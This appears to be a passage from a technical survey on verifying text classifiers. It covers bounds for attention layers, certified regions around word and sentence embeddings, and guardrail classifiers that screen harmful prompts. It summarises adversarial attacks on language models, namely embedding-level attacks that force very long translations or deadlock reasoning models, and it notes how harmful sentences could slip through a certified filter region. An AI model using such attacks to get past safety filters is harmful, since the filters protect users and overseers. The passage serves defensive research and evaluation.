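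For one-layer models, the new bounds hardly enlarged the certified radius. For six-layer models, the radius grew to as much as 3.6 times the established verifier's, and for TinyBERT to about 2.7 times. Deeper models have more to gain because looseness in one layer's bounds carries over into every later layer. The search takes 33 to 97 times as long. On SST, the average time for a six-layer model rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. A faster version that picks one of the two planes by a fixed rule took at most 1.7 times as long as the established verifier and enlarged the radius by up to 1.8 times, but it did worse than that verifier on some tasks.

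These gains are large only relative to a weak starting point. At a fixed radius, the search raised the proven margin of a three-layer model by an average of 0.46%, or by 1.6% when combined with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. The task is also much narrower than the one Jia and colleagues solved for convolutional networks, where every word could change at once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words.

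Ataei's results suggest that listed words may sometimes be easier to handle than a continuous region. An attention head compares a query, computed from the word at one position, with the words at all positions. It gives position j a score s_j and returns an average of values h_j with softmax weights. Measured along one direction, the output is

φ = Σ_j exp(s_j) h_j / Σ_j exp(s_j).

Fix the query and let every other position take any word from its list. To test whether φ can reach some number λ, multiply by the denominator, which is positive. The condition φ ≥ λ becomes

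Σ_j exp(s_j) (h_j − λ) ≥ 0.

Each term now depends only on the word at one position, so the verifier can choose the best word for each position separately. It then finds the exact maximum by trying different values of λ. With 20 positions and nine possible words at each, every trial requires computing 180 terms rather than checking about 10^19 texts. If the query's own word can also vary, the verifier repeats the calculation for each word allowed there.

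This approach doesn't work for boxes. Ataei proves that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, even with only two tokens. Enclosing the words in a box therefore makes this particular problem harder to solve and the result less precise. But the exact method is limited to the first layer, where each input vector depends on a single word. Later layers take vectors that mix information from the whole text, and no short list covers those.

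For continuous regions, Ataei's relaxation tracks the products between queries and keys, and its error shrinks with the square of the radius. On GPT-2 small, which represents each token as 768 numbers, it gave tighter bounds than two standard forms of linear bound propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN, on all 144 heads, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each bound covers a single head, so certifying a label would require carrying the bounds through all twelve blocks of the model.

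### Failures between the tokens

Better bounds can't help if the classifier actually fails at points between the token embeddings. How often this happens is hard to measure directly, but attacks give some indication. The earlier translation attack by Wang and colleagues often failed when it was limited to real tokens, but it always produced more than 500 output tokens when it could use arbitrary vectors. It started from 100 sentences whose normal translations had at most 75 tokens, and it could change 30%, 50% or all of the input positions, chosen at random.

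Wang and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was the projection back to real tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for reasoning models in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*. An effect they obtained with a freely chosen embedding disappeared after projection to the nearest real tokens.

For the translation model, a verifier that allowed arbitrary vectors at those positions could never prove a limit of 500 tokens, however precise it was. Of a million random replacements of 30% of the tokens with other real tokens, 79 gave translations of more than 100 tokens. The longest output in all the random searches had 312 tokens, from a six-token sentence. Some refusals to certify a shorter limit would therefore have been correct.

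An arbitrary vector can also lie far outside the convex hull of the vocabulary, let alone the hull of a few synonyms, so this experiment probably overstates the problem for the regions that verifiers use. The search by Geisler and colleagues stayed closer to those regions because it used only weighted averages of tokens, and it too seemed to find effective relaxed inputs much more easily than effective texts. But their averages could include any token in the vocabulary. For a hull around two or three near-synonyms, the small gap between attacked and certified accuracy in Jia and colleagues' trained networks suggests that failures between the words need not reduce certified accuracy much when training accounts for the whole box.

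## Do the certified vectors stand for the intended sentences?

Tighter bounds and better training help a verifier prove its theorem, but the theorem is about vectors. When the verifier draws a box around the embeddings of "best" and "better", a reader can tell from the word list which sentences the theorem covers. Many classifiers instead take a single vector that a sentence encoder computes from the whole text. Without a word list, it is hard to tell which sentences have vectors in a given region.

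Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for two problems. Most vectors in a region are not the embedding of any sentence, so a proof may cover very little text. A region can also contain a sentence with a different meaning, for which the certified label is wrong.

Their main example is a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks, as some recent laws require. A filter in front of the chatbot has to recognize the question in any wording, such as "Am I speaking with a person?" or "Aren't you a chatbot?" When they asked Vicuna, an open language model, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" from their data, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding lies in the region certified for the original, a correct proof guarantees that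 the filter will wrongly treat it as one.

The harm from a sentence that is wrongly inside the certified region depends on the label. A chatbot that mentions being a machine when nobody asked is only a nuisance. But if the certified label is "harmless", a dangerous sentence inside the region is guaranteed to pass the filter.

The problem also arises outside text. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) treats a deployed system as an embedding function, the network, and a function that turns the output back into something meaningful. A proof about the network is only one lemma, and another has to show that it implies the property people want for the whole system. The paper therefore argues that specifications must include the embedding function. When a controller receives a rescaled speed or distance, the rescaling is easy to undo, but nobody can do the same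 for a sentence encoder.

### Boxes around whole sentences

Casadio and colleagues make variants of each sentence. They use simple rules to add typos ("Are you a robt?") and change words ("Can u tell me if you are chatbot a?"), and a language model to rephrase the sentence. A sentence encoder turns the original and its variants into vectors, and the region to certify is the smallest box that contains them. The classifier is a small network with 30 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units.

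Before drawing the boxes, they rotate the coordinates to align with the directions in which the embeddings vary most. This makes the boxes smaller, as switching to a_1 + a_2 and a_1 − a_2 did for "best" and "better". A convex hull would be tighter still, but the computation needed to construct it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

They then use a gradient search to look for the vector with the highest loss in each box, and train the classifier to label that vector correctly. Unlike IBP training, this uses no proven bound, so a separate verifier has to check the result. They use ERAN, which is incomplete, and Marabou, which is complete.

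The proof covers only the small classifier, not the encoder in front of it. According to Casadio and colleagues, the best verifiers handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while the basic version of BERT has about 110 million.

They define three measures for a set of regions S_1, …, S_l that should all have the same label:

- Verifiability is the share of regions on which the verifier proves the label.
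- Generalisability is |V ∩ (S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|, where V is a set of embedded test sentences that should have this label. It is the share of those sentences that land in some region.
- Embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one embedded sentence with a different label.

### Small regions verify, large ones contain text

The experiments use two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences, half of which should make the chatbot disclose what it is. The other has 2,917 queries, including 1,417 medical questions that a chatbot should perhaps not answer. Casadio and colleagues built regions around the 3,400 robot questions and 989 of the medical ones. For comparison, they drew a fixed-size cube around each original sentence, without using any variants, and one large box around all the questions, shrunk to exclude sentences with the other label.

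The table gives the percentage of regions that ERAN verified and the percentage of test sentences inside any region, verified or not.

| Region | Robot: verified | Robot: sentences inside | Medical: verified | Medical: sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ±0.005 | 88.67 | 1.95 | 97.86 | 0.09 |
| Cubes, ±0.05 | 0.00 | 38.47 | 5.00 | 28.49 |
| One large box | 0.00 | 50.91 | 0.00 | 37.13 |
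| Boxes around variants | 1.80 | 47.67 | 50.09 | 28.74 |

Going by verifiability alone, one would choose the smallest cubes. For the medical questions, though, these contain 10 of 11,209 test sentences, so the proofs say almost nothing about text. Cubes ten times as wide contain far more sentences, but ERAN can verify hardly any of them. (The last row uses word changes for the robot questions and rephrasings for the medical ones.)

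Some of these failures are due to ERAN's loose bounds. Marabou verified 37.96% of the wide medical cubes and 61.57% of the medical boxes around rephrasings. For the robot questions, it verified 1.79% of the cubes and 11.69% of the boxes. In both cases it verified a larger share of the boxes, although the cubes contain a similar share of the test sentences. The average medical box has about 200 times the volume of a cube, so shape matters as well as size.

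Training on the boxes raised Marabou's share from 11.69% to 45.12% for the robot questions and from 61.57% to 82.24% for the medical ones, while test accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each dataset. Simply adding the variants to the training data did not help, and it lowered the share for the medical boxes to 38.22%. α,β-CROWN reached 88.41% with the network trained on the medical boxes.

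These shares should be read alongside the classifier's errors, because every box has the positive label. A classifier that called every sentence a medical question would pass all the tests. Training pushes the classifier in this direction. In a later experiment with robot questions, it caught 99% of real questions after training, up from 91%, but only 85% of its positive labels were correct, down from 96%. That may be a good trade for a safety filter.

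The group's method has also become a standard test for verifiers. Casadio and colleagues contributed a set of such boxes to the annual verification competition in 2024, and it was still in use in 2026. The competition awards 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). This is a sensible way to compare verifiers, but a good score doesn't show that the boxes contain any sentences beyond those used to build them.

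### Listed sentences and unseen ones

A hull built from listed tokens contains every listed sentence by construction. A box around sentence embeddings also contains the variants used to build it, but there is no general reason to expect the encoder to map any other sentence into the box, so this has to be shown for each one.

It is easy to compute a sentence's embedding and check whether each coordinate lies within the box, but one could just as well run the classifier on that sentence. A certificate is useful for sentences that nobody has checked yet, but the locations of their embeddings are unknown.

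A verifier can check a finite list of texts in full by running the encoder on each one. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, takes this approach and issues certificates only for declared, finite families of edits. A decoder may produce too many texts over a latent region to check this way. The verifier would then have to propagate bounds on the tokens through the encoder to prove the transfer condition, which brings back the difficulty of bounding transformers.

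Sampling gives a weaker result. Suppose someone draws n new paraphrases from a generator and all of them fall in the certified region. If a share p of the generator's output fell outside, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n, which is below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. With 3,000 samples, one can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the output falls outside. This is useful for ordinary traffic from that generator, but an attacker can search for any paraphrases that fall outside, and people may paraphrase differently from the generator.

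*Label Forensics* (2025) avoids the problem of vectors that correspond to no sentence by testing the classifier only on real text. It adds random noise to a sentence's embedding, decodes each noisy vector into text and classifies the result. A binary search then finds the most noise at which, for example, 70% of the texts keep their label. The result is an estimate, and in this example up to 30% of the texts may have a different label.

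The case for sentence regions is that they might cover useful text that nobody thought to list, such as a question phrased from scratch, which a list of synonyms can't include. As evidence, Casadio and colleagues report that their boxes contain 47.67% of 144,500 automatically altered sentences (see the table), though the boxes fill less than 10^−22 of the volume that the training sentences span. So the boxes are clearly in the right part of the space. But the test sentences are variants of the same originals as the sentences used to build the boxes, and were partly made by the same rules. Some rules, such as putting the verb in the past tense, nearly always give the same output, so the test set probably repeats some of the sentences used to build the boxes. The 47.67% also includes sentences in boxes that the verifier could not certify.

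Their last experiments count only verified boxes. They built each box from up to 16 variants, including rephrasings by Vicuna, and removed variants whose embeddings were too far from the original. With the best encoder, they report the following percentages:

| Dataset | Boxes verified | Sentences in verified boxes |
|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | 21.89 | 21.65 |
| Medical | 73.47 | 70.60 |

Casadio and colleagues take this as evidence that the regions generalize well, but the test sentences appear to be the same variants they generated to build the boxes. The test sets have 44,013 and 15,530 sentences, exactly the numbers of variants before any were removed. The two columns are also nearly equal, as they would be if each verified box contained only its own variants. Without the filtering step, 15.92% of the robot boxes were verified and these contained 19.00% of the sentences, so a few sentences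 may lie in neighbouring boxes. None of this measures how many new sentences the verified boxes would contain.

A rough calculation suggests that the share of new variants that fall inside a box could be low. If a new variant is drawn in the same way as the n sentences in a box, the chance that it has the highest or lowest value in a given coordinate, and so falls outside the box, is 2/(n + 1). With 17 sentences, this is 11%. If the 30 coordinates were independent, the new variant would be inside on all of them only about 3% of the time. But the coordinates are not independent, and another sentence's box may contain the variant, so the true share could be much higher, and measuring it would require a test on new sentences.

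### A test on held-out prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked with Casadio, ran such a test in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. They studied guardrail classifiers, which detect harmful prompts before a language model answers them. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew rotated boxes around the internal vectors of 9,900 toxic prompts. They then checked where the vectors of 100 other toxic prompts and 100 harmless ones fell relative to the boxes.

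A single box contained 83% of the held-out toxic prompts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Kezins and colleagues say this is because the larger model's representations of harm are spread over a wide area, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the difference. By the calculation above, a new prompt falls outside a given coordinate's range with probability 2/9,901. If the coordinates were independent, a box would contain 86% of new prompts in the smallest GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 44% in Llama's 4,096. Splitting the prompts into clusters with a box each raised Llama's share only to 28%.

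The interval rules are exact here because Kezins and colleagues verify only the classifier's last step, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates followed by a sigmoid. For all three classifiers, the lowest score fell below the threshold in every configuration they tried, so none passed.

Some of the failures are real errors on text. The toxic prompts used to build the boxes include some that scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80, so any region that includes those prompts must fail, however tightly it fits around them. Other parts of the boxes may contain no text, and nobody can turn the failing vectors back into prompts.

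As an alternative, Kezins and colleagues fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and computed the probability that a vector drawn from them scores above the threshold. At each classifier's standard threshold, this probability was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the distributions fit the vectors.

### Sentences with a different meaning

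Casadio and colleagues found very few embedding errors. They embedded 40,270 variants of sentences that do not ask about the chatbot's identity, and 101 of them landed in verified boxes for the best robot classifier. These errors affected three boxes, or 0.09% of all 3,400 and about 0.4% of those that verified. One of the 101 was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?" The medical data had no errors. Some of the robot errors may come from the dataset's labels, since the scrambled question "are robot you you a" is labelled negative.

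However, the measure does not detect the error in the chatbot example, because every variant inherits the label of its original. "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" therefore counts as a question about identity, and if it is inside a verified box, it raises generalisability instead of the embedding error.

Two annotators checked 290 variants to see how often the changes made the label wrong. For the typos and word changes in the robot data, they judged 1% and 5% of the labels wrong. For 50 rephrasings of robot questions by Vicuna, they judged 20% and 24% wrong. Each robot question has between three and four such rephrasings on average. If the sample is typical and the errors are spread evenly, more than half of the boxes, before filtering, were built with at least one sentence that is no longer a robot question. This is only a rough estimate, because the annotators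 often disagreed about which labels were wrong. For the medical rephrasings, they judged 4% and 0% wrong, though one annotator was unsure about 26%.

The filter removes a variant if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is 0.6 or less. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The filter discarded 33% of the robot rephrasings with one encoder and 18% with another. Casadio and colleagues did not check whether it discards the right ones. It also uses the encoder to measure similarity in meaning, although the encoder's reliability at this is part of what is in doubt. A second encoder may give a different result, a mismatch that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari studied with Sentence-BERT and FinBERT.

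Koomullil tested whether embedding distance tracks meaning, using edits to texts from the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. Edits that changed the meaning moved the embedding further than edits that preserved it in 98% to 100% of cases for long paragraphs, but in only 20% to 30% for short, deliberately difficult queries. For the remaining queries, any ball around the query that contains all the tested paraphrases also contains at least one edit with a different meaning. Questions to a chatbot are usually short, so the robot example may have the same problem, although a well-shaped box can exclude points that a ball includes.

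Curved regions may help further. In *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, Bedratyuk (2026) generated more than 300,000 sentences from templates and found that curved surfaces fit the embeddings of similar sentences better than flat ones. A box or convex hull around a curved cloud always includes some space away from the surface, and that space may contain no sentences, or sentences of another kind. A curved region would fit more closely, but most verifiers can't take one as input.

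Whatever the shape of the certified region, someone still has to decide which sentences mean the same thing. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an input and a meaning measures how strongly the input expresses that meaning. Koomullil also states the judgement that two texts are paraphrases as an assumption, which the proof doesn't check.
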